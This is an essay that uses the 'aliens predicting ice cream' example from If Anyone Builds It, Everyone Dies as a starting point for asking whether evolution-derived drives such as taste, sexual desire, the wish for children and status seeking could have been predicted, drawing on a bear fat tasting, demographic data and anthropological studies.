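The critic's dish became an example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers cannot foresee what a powerful AI will want. They imagine aliens who study human evolution, learn that human ancestors needed fat and sugar for energy, and also salt, and try to work out what humans will like to eat. As Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) summarizes it, the aliens would predict something fatty, sweet and salty. Raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description better than ice cream does, yet people buy ice cream. SuperSummary's study guide to the book adds the book's example of sucralose, which some people deliberately choose although it provides no energy.

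A critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws the opposite lesson from ice cream, arguing that nearly all organisms have very normal preferences and that humans like ice cream but not jet fuel. "Humans will want dense chemical energy" would have been a bad prediction, since jet fuel contains more energy per gram than any food. But the aliens only need to know something about digestion to rule jet fuel out, which leaves a fairly narrow range of foods that includes ice cream. The reviewer is right that human tastes are far from random, but this doesn't help anyone pick ice cream out of that range.

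The aliens may have been right about the drive even if they were wrong about what shops sell. That depends on whether humans would enjoy the dish if they tried it, which nobody had checked.

### The tasting

The blogger Signore Galilei tested this in November 2025 by serving bear fat with local honey and flaky salt to fellow participants at Inkhaven, a writing residency. The fat was rendered rather than raw, for safety. It looked rather like a scoop of ice cream and tasted like the fat on a steak, but stronger and smoother. Signore Galilei gave the dish 6 or 7 out of 10. About ten people tried it, and six answered a survey about how much they had enjoyed it and how much they enjoy ice cream.

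| Taster | Bear fat, honey and salt | Ice cream | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | Ice cream |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | Bear fat |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | Ice cream |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | Bear fat |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | Ice cream |

Nobody gave the bear fat less than 7, and both foods averaged 8.5.

This is very weak evidence about which food people prefer. The tasters wanted to try bear fat and liked it enough to stay and fill in a form. It was new to them, and they compared it with their memory of ice cream. The honey and salt were high quality, while the ice cream they had in mind may have been ordinary. Many of them probably knew about the argument and may have enjoyed seeing the aliens' prediction do well. Even without these biases, five people with a preference are too few. If four out of five people in the world preferred ice cream, a group of five would still show at least this much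 support for the bear fat about 26% of the time.

The tasting is better evidence for the weaker claim that people can enjoy the dish at all. Existing foods also support that claim. One taster suggested whipping the fat, as in akutaq, an Arctic dish of whipped fat and berries. Maple-glazed bacon, which sells well, is also sweet, salty and fatty. Signore Galilei still thinks the book's argument has some merit, since ice cream is what fills the shops, but concludes that maybe "the aliens knew a little more about us than Yudkowsky gave them credit for".

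### Farming, digestion and hindsight

Yudkowsky replied that bear fat with honey is not a popular supermarket treat, and he suspected that some of his admirers were keen to prove him wrong. He asked why nobody was trying to make money from it if a third of the people who tried it really preferred it to ice cream.

One answer is that bears are hard to farm because they are dangerous, breed slowly, and eat some meat, each calorie of which takes about ten calories of plants to produce. Cows eat grass, and a farmer can milk one for years without killing it. Aliens who knew this could have worked out that a species with farms would get its fat from cattle and its sugar from plants. On this view, they failed to predict ice cream because they stopped reasoning too early.

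Farming can't be the whole explanation, though. Pigs are easy to keep, and lard is cheap, spreadable and easy to mix with honey and salt. People in some places eat something like this, but it has never been nearly as popular as ice cream. Defenders of the aliens therefore point to digestion. People can eat a bowlful of cream, in which the fat is already dispersed in water as tiny droplets, but a bowlful of pure fat makes many people feel sick. If that is right, ice cream wins partly because people can comfortably eat more of it, and the aliens would have needed to study the human stomach as well as human taste.

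Everyone who offers these explanations has eaten ice cream, so the problem of hindsight arises again, and the points about bears and droplets of fat can't remove it. The commenter who proposed the explanation about digestion admitted that they thought of it only after finding out what it is like to consume a lot of pure fat, and agreed that "plant sugar and cream" is much easier to predict than ice cream itself. Others replied that a favourite food is easy to explain after the fact, and asked whether the same reasoning could predict something its author didn't already know.

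But the defenders can reasonably object to rules that make the aliens predict a farmed, frozen dessert from the savannah alone, without information that a real observer could have picked up along the way. People domesticated cattle thousands of years before anyone made ice cream, so an observer who kept watching could have compared how humans responded to cream and to lard, and revised her forecast in time.

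Both sides could test their claims on a country whose food they don't know. They could try to name its most popular sweets from a list of its crops, animals and cooking equipment. A general guess, such as "something with fat, starch and sugar", would probably score well, since many cuisines include fried dough in syrup. Naming the exact dish would be much harder. The difference between the two scores would measure the aliens' chances more fairly than explanations for ice cream do.

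## Sexual desire and contraception

People taste sugar within seconds of eating it, but a birth comes about nine months after the sex that caused it, and most sex causes no birth. Suppose a couple have sex twice a week, with a 2% chance of a successful birth each time, the figure Samuelson and Swinkels mention. They would wait about 25 weeks on average for a conception and another 38 for the baby. By then they would have had sex about 125 times, and they could not tell from anything they felt which time led to the birth.

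People who found sex pleasant in itself did not need to learn its value from the births that followed. Caring for a baby also gives quick feedback, because a parent who picks up a crying infant soon finds out whether it helped. Planning to have a child gives no such feedback, and it mattered less, since people who enjoyed sex and became attached to their babies would have raised children without planning to have any. An observer applying the economists' three conditions would therefore have expected a strong desire for sex, a strong attachment to infants and a weaker desire to have children.

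She might also have predicted that men's and women's desires would differ. In *The Evolution of Human Sexuality* (1979), Donald Symons argued that they should, because a brief encounter could bring a man another child with little effort, while a woman who conceived faced pregnancy and years of nursing. He used homosexuality as a test. Men who desire women have to compromise with what women want, but gay men have to compromise only with other men, and Symons noted that many gay men in the 1970s had far more partners than lesbians did. None of this sex could produce a child, so the desire did not depend on the prospect of one. But Symons knew the pattern before he explained it, and the social life of the period may explain some of the difference.

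### Why women can't tell when they are fertile

A female chimpanzee has a conspicuous swelling around the days when she can conceive. Women have no comparable sign, and they can't reliably recognize their own fertile days. There are many theories about how women benefited from men not knowing when these days were. According to the male investment hypothesis, a man who couldn't tell when a woman was fertile had more reason to stay and provide for her children. Symons suggested that women who were willing to have sex throughout the cycle received more meat from hunters.

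Nancy Burley, in a 1979 article in the *American Naturalist*, asked why women themselves couldn't tell when they were fertile. She argued that once human ancestors were intelligent enough to connect sex with pregnancy, a woman who recognized her fertile days could avoid sex on them. Many women would have done so, because childbirth was painful and dangerous. They would have had fewer children than women who couldn't recognize their fertile days, so the ability disappeared.

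The difference in number of children need not have been large. If women who recognized their fertile days had raised 3.6 children on average and other women had raised 4, the ratio of women without the ability to women with it would have doubled about every seven generations.

The Society for Menstrual Cycle Research's *newsflash women threaten men* (2011) criticizes researchers for often citing Burley's article but largely ignoring its main conclusion. *Self-Deception about Fecundity in Women* (2020) takes up this idea in a descriptive model. It treats three findings together as a kind of self-deception: women generally can't recognize their fertile days, the day of ovulation varies widely, and people unconsciously give and respond to cues of fertility. In the model, the chance of conception depends on how far the partners agree in wanting sex.

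ASU News' *Competition among human females likely contributed to concealed ovulation* (2021) describes a different explanation from Athena Aktipis and her colleagues. They suspected that women were aggressive towards other women who showed signs of ovulating, and that hiding these signs therefore kept a woman safer. They tested this with an agent-based model, which simulates many interacting individuals, and concluded that rivalry between women probably contributed to concealed ovulation. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism would work, but not that it operated in human ancestors. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

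Burley's hypothesis also requires that women avoided births that would have increased their fitness. If they had mostly used their knowledge of when they were ovulating to wait until an older child was weaned, they might have raised more children to adulthood, and selection would have favoured the ability to detect ovulation.

If Burley is right, however, her argument offers another explanation for why the wish for descendants is so weak, a question the economists' models left open. Selection would have made conception harder to avoid instead of making women want babies more. The conflict behind contraception would also be very old, because people would have wanted sex without pregnancy ever since they understood that one led to the other. An observer who had thought of Burley's argument could have predicted a demand for contraception long before anyone invented a reliable method, although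 Burley published the argument 19 years after American regulators approved the pill.

### The wish for children

Even if the desire for children is generally weak, some people feel it strongly. The American researchers Gary and Sandra Brase reported in 2012 that both men and women experience "baby fever", a sudden longing for a baby, though women do so more often. Pleasant contact with babies was associated with a stronger longing, while crying, mess and the thought of what a child would cost were associated with a weaker one. The Finnish sociologist Anna Rotkirch collected written accounts from women, some of whom described a physical longing that surprised them. Both studies rely on self-reports, so they can't show how much of the longing is inherited.

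The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) recently surveyed 108,926 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries. Eight in ten said that the joy and happiness children bring was an important reason for having them, and no other reason scored higher (UNFPA, *Findings Overview*, 2026). More than 90% wanted at least one child and 9% wanted none, according to the Austrian newspaper Krone (*Fast alle Erwachsenen bis 39 Jahre wollen Kinder*). Even among childless people aged 35 to 39, 79% of men and 72% of women still wanted to become parents (UN News, *Young people value partnership and parenthood but barriers block their dreams*, 2026). The sample included only internet users, and UNFPA warns against treating the results as estimates for whole populations (*Lives, Choices and Futures*, 2026).

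Even if a liking for having children is a drive, people probably learn from those around them how many to want. Two was the most common ideal in five of the survey's seven regional groups, but larger families were more popular in the other two, which cover most of sub-Saharan Africa. The survey can't separate the wish to have a child from the wish to look after one, because someone who expects joy from children may be looking forward to either. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* lists these as different desires.

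Many people don't end up with the number of children they wanted. Mascarenhas's *Young people want families, children. UN report flags what’s stopping them* reports that about a quarter of those aged 35 to 39 had fewer children than they wanted by that age, and that 72% of respondents cited money as a reason for not having children. In an earlier survey of about 14,000 people in 14 countries, around one in five didn't expect to have the number they wanted (UNFPA's *fertility fallacy five things you didn’t know about global fertility rates*). Population Connection's *The “real fertility crisis”?* breaks this down into 11% who expected too few and 7% who expected too many, with another 45% unsure or unwilling to say. Among people aged 50 and over, only 38% had reached their ideal number.

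Money probably can't account for the whole gap. Singapore is rich and has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives this financial year, yet its fertility rate was 0.87 children per woman in 2025 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). People seem to sincerely want children but still put off having them for a job, a flat or a better partner. They don't put off eating for years for such reasons. The comparison is a little unfair, since a missed meal matters sooner, but it fits the expectation that the wish to have children would be the weaker drive.

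### The drive and the device

Reliable contraception has been widely available for only two or three generations, too short a time for selection to have changed sexual desire much. People still want sex much as their ancestors did, but they can now have it without having children. Contraception is therefore more like sucralose, which keeps the taste of sugar without the energy, than like ice cream, which is a new object for an old drive. Sex still sometimes leads to unintended pregnancy, which one in three adults in the 14-country survey had experienced (UN News' *Social and economic barriers, not choice, driving global fertility crisis* (2025)).

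An observer could have predicted sexual desire without foreseeing contraceptives, and some use of contraception without knowing which kind.

| Prediction | What she would need to know | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Humans will enjoy sex | They reproduce by mating | Very high |
| They will sometimes want sex without a baby | Babies are costly, and people know where they come from | High |
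| They will look for ways to prevent births | People plan ahead and make tools | High |
| They will take a hormone tablet | Twentieth-century chemistry | Very low |
| They will average about two children each | How the wish for children competes with work, housing and everything else | Low |

The table was written with hindsight, and the third prediction is the easiest to make too confidently. She might have expected selection to quickly strengthen the wish for children in any species clever enough to avoid having them. But she could have seen that a conflict was likely without knowing anything about condoms or hormonal contraceptives.

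The last prediction is difficult even for professionals with detailed records of living people. The UN's projection of world population in 2100 fell from 11.21 billion in its 2015 report to 10.18 billion in its 2024 report, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier.

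Demographers have a much better record on shorter-term forecasts. According to [Re]Group Weekly's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, the UN predicted in 1984, to within a few months, when the eight billionth person would be born. Demographers can count the girls who will be old enough to have children in twenty years, but they don't know how many children those girls will decide to have.

### How sudden was the break?

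Yudkowsky has written that humans acquired a lot of new technology, including contraception, "in one very fast burst" compared with the speed of selection. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects that people have always had some control over family size through infanticide and fatal neglect, even if modern contraception is recent. On this account, foragers had smaller families because children were a burden to them, and farmers had larger ones because children could work. If so, humans inherited a way of weighing children against other things and still use it.

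Historians and anthropologists have found many such controls. Among the !Kung, Kalahari foragers studied in the 1960s and 1970s, women had fewer than five children on average, about four years apart. Frequent nursing, which suppresses ovulation, was probably a large part of the reason, so the spacing may not have been deliberate. In parts of West Africa, custom forbade couples to have sex for two years or more after a birth. Women in north-western Europe often married in their mid-twenties, and a substantial minority never married. Withdrawal before ejaculation appears in the Book of Genesis, and in 1778 the French writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that even villagers had learned to prevent conception.

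Of these methods, only withdrawal separates sex from conception as the pill does. Abstinence means giving up sex, and infanticide comes after the birth. Spacing births may even have increased fitness. To take invented figures, a woman who had ten babies two years apart might see 35% of them reach adulthood, which is 3.5 children. If she had five babies four years apart, 75% might reach adulthood, which is 3.75. Fewer births therefore don't always mean fewer descendants. The older methods are good evidence that people limited births before the pill, but weaker evidence that they limited them below the number that was best for fitness.

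The demographic transition, the long fall in death rates and then birth rates, is better evidence for that. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, when withdrawal was probably the main method of contraception. In England and Wales, women had about five children on average in the 1870s and fewer than two by the early 1930s. The United States approved the pill in 1960, so the pill can't have started either decline. Rubber condoms and diaphragms were available during the English decline, though withdrawal, abstinence and abortion were also common.

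For the world as a whole, the fall came later, when modern methods were spreading. [Re]Group Weekly puts the peak in 1963.

| Year | Births per woman worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | About 5 |
| 1990 | 3.31 |
| 2024 | 2.25 |
| 2026, UN projection | 2.23 |
| 2026, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 2.19 at most |

The last row comes from *Terra Incognita*, a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who adjusted the UN's figure to account for recent birth registrations. They put the replacement rate, at which a population would eventually stop growing or shrinking, at about 2.20 for the whole world. Global fertility may have fallen below that rate for the first time, but Qazinform reports that they accept the gap is within measurement error. UNFPA's rounded figure for 2026 is 2.2 (*UN agency* (2026)). The UN has postponed its next full revision to 2027.

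New contraceptives don't explain the recent declines in fertility well. In the Philippines, the fertility rate fell from 2.7 children per woman in 2017 to 1.7 in 2025 without any important new method appearing, although better access to existing methods may have contributed. Aris reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick tested income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanization as explanations, and that none fitted the worldwide pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

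The break was therefore gradual relative to a human lifetime, and it began well before the pill. Yudkowsky's claim holds up better on the timescale of natural selection, because only about nine generations have passed since Moheau complained about the villagers.

### Do people still track fitness?

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) argues that people regularly give up fitness for other things. He imagines an offer to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that better serves the same useful functions, such as leading her to safe places with plenty of food. The offer includes extra attractiveness to make up for anything she loses with potential partners. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse and expects others would too. He also thinks most parents would still love their children if the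 children somehow no longer had DNA. He concedes that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, since selection would probably have made it already.

Critics reply that planning births can serve fitness. A child born at the wrong time may do badly or prevent the birth of a better-timed one, so using a condom doesn't prove that someone has stopped caring about descendants. Noble families planned marriages for generations to continue their lines. Shoshannah Tekofsky wrote in the comments on Soares's post that she knew people, mostly women, who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. She considered waiting for a better partner a reasonable trade between number and quality. Another commenter, tailcalled, answered that such people are a small minority and that most parents now invest far more in each child than its survival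 requires.

Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) tested the argument about quality by following the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. Children from small families did better in education and income, and so did their own children, but they did not have more descendants. At least in twentieth-century Sweden, having fewer children improved a family's social position but reduced its fitness.

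The wish to continue a family line is also weaker evidence of a desire to pass on genes than it seems. Roman emperors adopted heirs, and Japanese families with businesses to pass on have often adopted grown men. The name and property continued, but the adopted heir might carry none of the family's gene variants. People who cared about their line in this way were pursuing another proxy, though one that usually went along with having descendants.

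Donating eggs or sperm is a more direct test because it lets people have descendants without sex or child care. A child conceived from donated sperm inherits as much of the donor's DNA as one he raises himself. With *r* at one-half, ten such children would count for five, compared with one for two children raised at home, and would take him a few visits to a clinic. Ben Pace argued in the same comments that people who really wanted to maximize fitness would have seized on this technology, and that women could have dozens of children by paying others to carry their eggs. Thomas Kwa added that women don't even encourage their male relatives to donate sperm.

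Tekofsky replied that a woman who hired surrogates on that scale would meet a severe backlash, which might harm her children's prospects. She also thought that someone too afraid to do what would be best for her fitness can still be maximizing it, within the limits of what she can bring herself to do. Her first point is reasonable for surrogacy but doesn't explain why sperm clinics in several countries pay donors or import sperm to meet demand. Her second would make the claim nearly impossible to refute, because any failure could be blamed on such a limit.

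A few people do behave as Pace describes. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children through sperm donation to stop donating. If most men wanted what he apparently wanted, clinics would have no shortage of donors.

### Could selection raise birth rates again?

Before people could control births, almost anyone who desired sex was likely to have children, whether or not they wanted them. With contraception, having children depends much more on wanting them. Tekofsky therefore expects selection to act directly on the desire for children, so that in a few generations people will mostly descend from those who wanted children regardless of their sex drive.

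Martin Kolk and his colleagues explored a similar idea in two models in 2014, which *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* summarizes. They distinguish the preference for large or small families that people inherit from their parents, by whatever route, from the lifestyle people adopt. Although 80% of the population starts with an inherited preference for small families, high fertility inevitably takes over if children reliably take after their parents. Low fertility can last only if society keeps producing new lifestyles that favour small families.

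A simplified example shows why. Suppose that 80% of couples have 1.5 children on average and 20% have 3, and that all the children have families the same size as their parents' and marry people from similar families. The average is 1.8. Over the next three generations, the large-family group grows to a third of the population, then half, then two-thirds, and the average rises to 2.0, 2.25 and 2.5. Now suppose that 40% of the children from large families choose small ones. The large-family group then stays at 20%, and the average stays at 1.8. For that to continue, something must keep attracting 40% of these children to small families in every generation, including the descendants of people who were not attracted before.

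Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, applied the idea to the UN's projections. The UN assumed that fertility in countries that had completed the transition would settle near a long-term level. When Collins and Page instead assumed that children partly inherit their parents' fertility, projected birth rates rose again and the projected world population was larger.

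How soon this could happen depends on how closely children resemble their parents. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* confirms that the family sizes of parents and children tend to go together, and reports that an early study of upper-class British families found correlations between 0.04 and 0.21 for mothers and daughters. Suppose that women in some country have 1.8 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. Large families contribute more people to the next generation, so the average person grew up in a family with

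1.8 + 1.5 / 1.8 ≈ 2.63

children, which is 0.83 more than the average woman has. If the next generation keeps between 0.04 and 0.21 of this difference, the average rises by between 0.03 and 0.17 children per generation. It would take about two generations to get back to 2.1 at the higher figure and about nine at the lower one, provided that the link stayed equally strong and nothing else changed.

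Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that the average country lost about 0.062 births per woman each year between 1950 and 2023. That is nearly 1.9 births over thirty years, more than ten times the larger of those gains. Fertility can't fall forever, so selection could eventually outweigh the decline, but the resemblance in family size between parents and children might weaken first. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after allowing for social background, the link was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born some 35 years earlier. Most earlier studies of developed countries found the link stable or growing, though some followed fewer generations or controlled for fewer other influences.

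Birth rates could recover without people wanting children more. People would also leave more descendants if they were careless with contraception, disliked using it, or belonged to a religion that forbade it and kept most of its children as members. Someone trying in 2026 to predict what selection will make people want would therefore face much the same difficulty as an observer on the savannah. She could foresee that something that leads people to have more children would spread, but not what it would be.

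## Status seeking

People put off having children for promotions and better flats, which bring them status as well as comfort. In the Uppsala study, families that had fewer children rose in society but ended up with fewer descendants. An observer might have expected humans to care about status because it helped their ancestors have children, but she would hardly have expected them to have fewer children to get it.

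### Rank by fear and rank by respect

A person's *status* is her rank in a group, which shows in how readily others give way to her or seek her approval. *Dominance* is rank that rests on threat, as when people obey a man because he might hurt them. *Prestige* is rank that others give freely, out of respect. A manager who got his job because his uncle owns the firm may have dominance without prestige, if his staff work late for fear of being fired but don't admire him.

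People also defer to others who pose no danger to them, for less obvious reasons. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) explains this by how humans learn. Someone who copies the best hunter will usually hunt better than someone who copies a hunter at random, so selection favoured people who could tell which hunters were most successful. Learners pick up little from a distance, so selection also favoured a readiness to flatter and defer to skilled people in return for time close to them, and this deference gives skilled people high rank.

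### Do people want respect for itself?

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the desire for status, by which they meant prestige alone, is fundamental. They contrast a fundamental motive such as hunger with a child's wish for ice cream, which is close to the difference between a drive and a learned want. To count as fundamental, a motive had to affect long-term well-being, produce many kinds of behaviour, and appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. It also could not be derived from another motive, as the desire for status would be if people wanted respect only for what it brings them.

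In one set of studies, people whose friends, colleagues or neighbours respected them were happier. Someone one standard deviation higher in status was on average 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. Happy people may find it easier to win respect, but when business students graduated and joined new groups of colleagues, their happiness rose if their status was higher than it had been among their classmates and fell if it was lower. In an experiment, making some people feel higher in status than others also made them report greater well-being.

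The link between respect and happiness remained when researchers allowed for how accepted people felt. This is evidence against the view, held by some psychologists, that people seek respect only because they want to be liked and accepted. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected predicted people's feelings better than satisfying any other need did. The survey's measure of respect also included whether people felt proud of something, so it mixed respect with achievement.

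The desire for status also seems competitive. *Striving for superiority* reports a laboratory experiment with 226 participants in which people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone did. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that seeing one's status as high was good for psychological health, but aspiring to high status was not. Similarly, eating is pleasant but craving food is not.

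None of this proves that the wish for status is inherited. Anderson and colleagues point out that even someone who rejects evolutionary arguments should expect people everywhere to want status, because respected people get attention, influence and better access to scarce things. A child who repeatedly got these benefits from being respected might come to enjoy respect itself. Experimenters can test whether newborns like sugar by putting some on their tongues, but they have no equally simple test of whether newborns enjoy respect. The case for an inherited status drive therefore depends more on the presence of status seeking in every culture. That is weaker evidence, because every culture also rewards the people it respects.

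### Status and children in 33 societies

An observer who applied the economists' three conditions could have predicted a drive for status, provided that higher rank led to more descendants. Human ancestors had lived in groups for millions of years, so the benefits of rank were probably stable. People found out every day whether others listened to them or ignored them. They would also have found it hard to judge what a neighbour's good opinion was worth, since it might matter most in a famine or a feud years later.

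*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) tested this by combining 288 statistical results from 46 studies. It left out industrial societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. The studies measured men's status by strength or size, hunting skill, wealth, or political influence. Their measures of reproductive success included births, surviving children, child deaths, number of wives or affairs, and the wife's age or health.

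Many anthropologists describe foragers as egalitarian. If so, rank may have mattered little until people had farms and herds to fight over. Von Rueden and Jaeggi therefore compared societies that got their food in different ways, and did a similar analysis of other primates.

| Group | Number of results | Association with status | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 64 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
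| Gardeners with hand tools | 108 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Farmers with ploughs or draught animals | 101 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Herders | 15 | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| All 33 societies | 288 | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Other primates, male rank and mating only | 53 | 0.80 | 0.43 to 1.19 |

The associations are correlations on a stretched scale, which hardly changes small values but turns a correlation of 0.66 into 0.80. The association between status and surviving children did not differ significantly among the four types of society. It varied more with marriage customs, and was about 0.30 where some men had several wives, compared with 0.19 where all marriages were monogamous.

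A correlation of 0.19 means that status accounts for less than 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success, but that could still have been enough for selection to favor a desire for status. Suppose that men in some society have four children on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and that status causes the association. A gene variant that made men want status slightly more, and so raised their rank by a tenth of a standard deviation, would give each of them about 0.05 more children. The variant would double relative to its alternative in about 60 generations if it helped women equally, or in about 120 generations (roughly 3,000 years) if it did nothing for women.

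Status may not be the whole cause, because a good hunter can feed his children better whether or not anyone admires him. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* helps to separate the possibilities. Among the Tsimane, who live by foraging and gardening in the Bolivian Amazon, men who could win fights had more children within marriage than other men of their age. So did respected men, and fewer of their children died. The strongest link between status and fitness seems to be that respected men married women who had started having children earlier. Respected men did not get more food from their neighbours than other men did.

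Wealth does not seem to be necessary either. *Polygyny without wealth* reports that among the BaYaka, central African foragers, popularity in gift games predicted which men had more than one wife.

There is much less evidence about women, since von Rueden and Jaeggi's results all concern men. They mention an argument that women gain more from a few strong supporters than from a high position in the whole community, but add that women in non-industrial societies often help make community decisions and settle disputes, especially where inheritance passes through the female line. The Tsimane researchers describe women's competition for status as less overt than men's but equally important. Women may therefore have the same drive as men, but nobody can infer that from the results for men.

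### When status stopped bringing children

In modern cities, the link between status and number of children seemed to have reversed. In *Social versus reproductive success*, Vining (1986) reviewed evidence that people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. He called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, which studies social behaviour in terms of natural selection. The exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining noted that sociobiologists who believed that successful people had more children usually cited these generations.

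Vining's evidence was a bigger problem for the view that people try to maximize their fitness than for the view that they carry out inherited adaptations, which predicts only that they will keep wanting status.

In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, Pérusse (1993) found no correlation between status and number of children in a representative sample of French-Canadian men. He then used how often the men had sex to estimate how many children they could have fathered without contraception. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this estimate. He concluded that high-status men would still have more children if it weren't for contraception and monogamy.

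On this account, higher status still led to more sex, but no longer to more children. The size of the effect is hard to believe. If a single measure of status accounted for 62% of the variation, the correlation would be nearly 0.8, which is higher than the 0.66 for rank and mating in other primates and about four times the figure for societies with little contraception. Pérusse's estimate also relies on men's reports of their sexual behaviour, and men who care about their standing may exaggerate. His result is better evidence that status still led to more sex than of how many children it would otherwise have produced.

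More recent national data suggest that the link between status and number of children has not fully broken, at least for men. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, added up the incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 over their working lives. Richer men had more children in every generation. Among women born in the 1940s, those with little or no income had the most children, but in later generations they had the fewest. As Kolk explains in *Income and fertility*, much of the pattern comes from poor people who have no children. When he counted only earnings, without parental benefits, women who earned more had more children only among those born in the 1970s.

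In *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, Ghaznavi, Sakamoto and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern among Japanese men in their forties, with a widening gap between the low-income group (under 3 million yen a year) and the high-income group (at least 6 million).

| Men born in | Children, low income | Children, high income | Childless, low income | Childless, high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–1947 | 1.74 | 2.10 | 25.7% | 6.9% |
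| 1971–1975 | 0.73 | 1.60 | 62.8% | 20.0% |

The men in the second row were 40 to 44 when they answered, about five years younger than those in the first, so some may have become fathers since. Among Japanese women born between 1956 and 1970, those with degrees had fewer children than those without, but this difference had disappeared among women born in 1971–1975.

These studies measure income, which isn't the same as respect. Children also affect their parents' incomes, so neither study shows that higher income leads people to have more children. Sweden makes it unusually easy to combine work and family, and Kolk doubts that many of his findings apply elsewhere. But the figures show that Vining's pattern isn't a fixed feature of modern life. Within about a century, the link between status and number of children has been negative, positive and negative again, and among men in at least two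 countries it is now positive. People have probably wanted status about as much over that time, since selection could not have changed the drive much in so short a period. An observer who predicted the drive would have been right throughout, but to predict whether it led to more children, she would also have needed to know about wages, schools and marriage.

### A drive whose object depends on the group

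Unlike the taste for sweetness, status seeking has no fixed target. People enjoy being respected, and what earns respect varies from group to group.

Anderson and colleagues write that someone who wants status in a small traditional society should practise hunting, while someone in a design firm should work on being creative. In a university research group studied in 1954, technical skill brought respect and income did not. Tsimane men used to earn respect through hunting, public speaking and leadership, and they now also earn it by knowing how to get goods from the market and deal with life in town. In Samoa, a man's traditional waist-to-knee tattoo brings him honour, while many Japanese bathhouses turn away tattooed customers. Scientists compare how often other publications cite their work. A Catholic priest earns respect in a role that forbids him to marry, so the drive for status, which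 once went along with having children, can lead a man to have none.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi's results are consistent with this view. The association between status and reproductive success did not differ significantly whether status came from strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. This consistency surprised the researchers, according to a press release from Emory University (2016). A drive for whatever earns respect would have stayed useful when people began to keep cattle, whereas a drive specifically for hunting skill would not. This may be why selection did not tie the drive to one skill or resource.

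An observer could have predicted some of what groups admire. According to Anderson and colleagues, people respect those who seem able and willing to help them reach their own goals. If the observer knew that a band lived on large game, she could have guessed that it would admire good hunters. But people judge usefulness by appearances, so someone confident but incompetent can also win respect.

People also copy others in choosing whom to admire, so which skills earn status depends on chance. Suppose a new village has one admirer of carving and one of wrestling, and each newcomer adopts the taste of a villager picked at random. After many newcomers have arrived, the share who admire carving is equally likely to be anything from none to all, so two times in three, one skill will have at least twice as many admirers as the other. An observer who knew exactly how the villagers formed their tastes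 could predict that such villages would differ, but not which of them would honour carvers. Ev's humans could end up with different fashions for the same reason.

The entry "Humans will want whatever their group admires" is specific enough to be proved wrong. It implies that people will compare themselves mainly with those around them, and several studies in Anderson and colleagues' review support this. People in England were more satisfied with life if they earned more than others in their area of about 5,000 people, and a Danish study found a similar effect among about 200 neighbouring households. Losing a job hurt people more when most of those around them had work. The entry also gives more specific predictions once the observer learns what a group admires. If the group admires hunters, young men should practise hunting more than they need to for food, and they should practise less if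 the group stops admiring hunters.

The observer could therefore list the right drive and still fail to predict much of the behaviour it produces. In the ice cream case, she lacked information about later technology. With status, she would lack information she needed even if technology never changed, because two bands that used the same tools and hunted the same animals could come to admire different things.

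### Rank in other animals

Other primates that live in groups also have ranks, and rank predicts mating success much better in them than in humans. Someone could object that the status drive was predictable only because humans descend from such animals. In that case, knowing the human environment would have added almost nothing to the prediction, as with sweetness.

The objection is right about a general concern with rank. But ancestry and environment are hard to separate here, because human ancestors also lived in groups. Testing whether group living produces ranking requires looking at animals that evolved group living separately. Hens have a pecking order, and their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 300 million years ago. Group living alone isn't enough, since a herring in a shoal of thousands can hardly keep track of its rank. Ranking makes sense where the same individuals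 meet repeatedly and compete for things that one of them can keep from the others. Human ancestors lived in such conditions, so an observer could have predicted ranking from the environment without knowing anything about apes.

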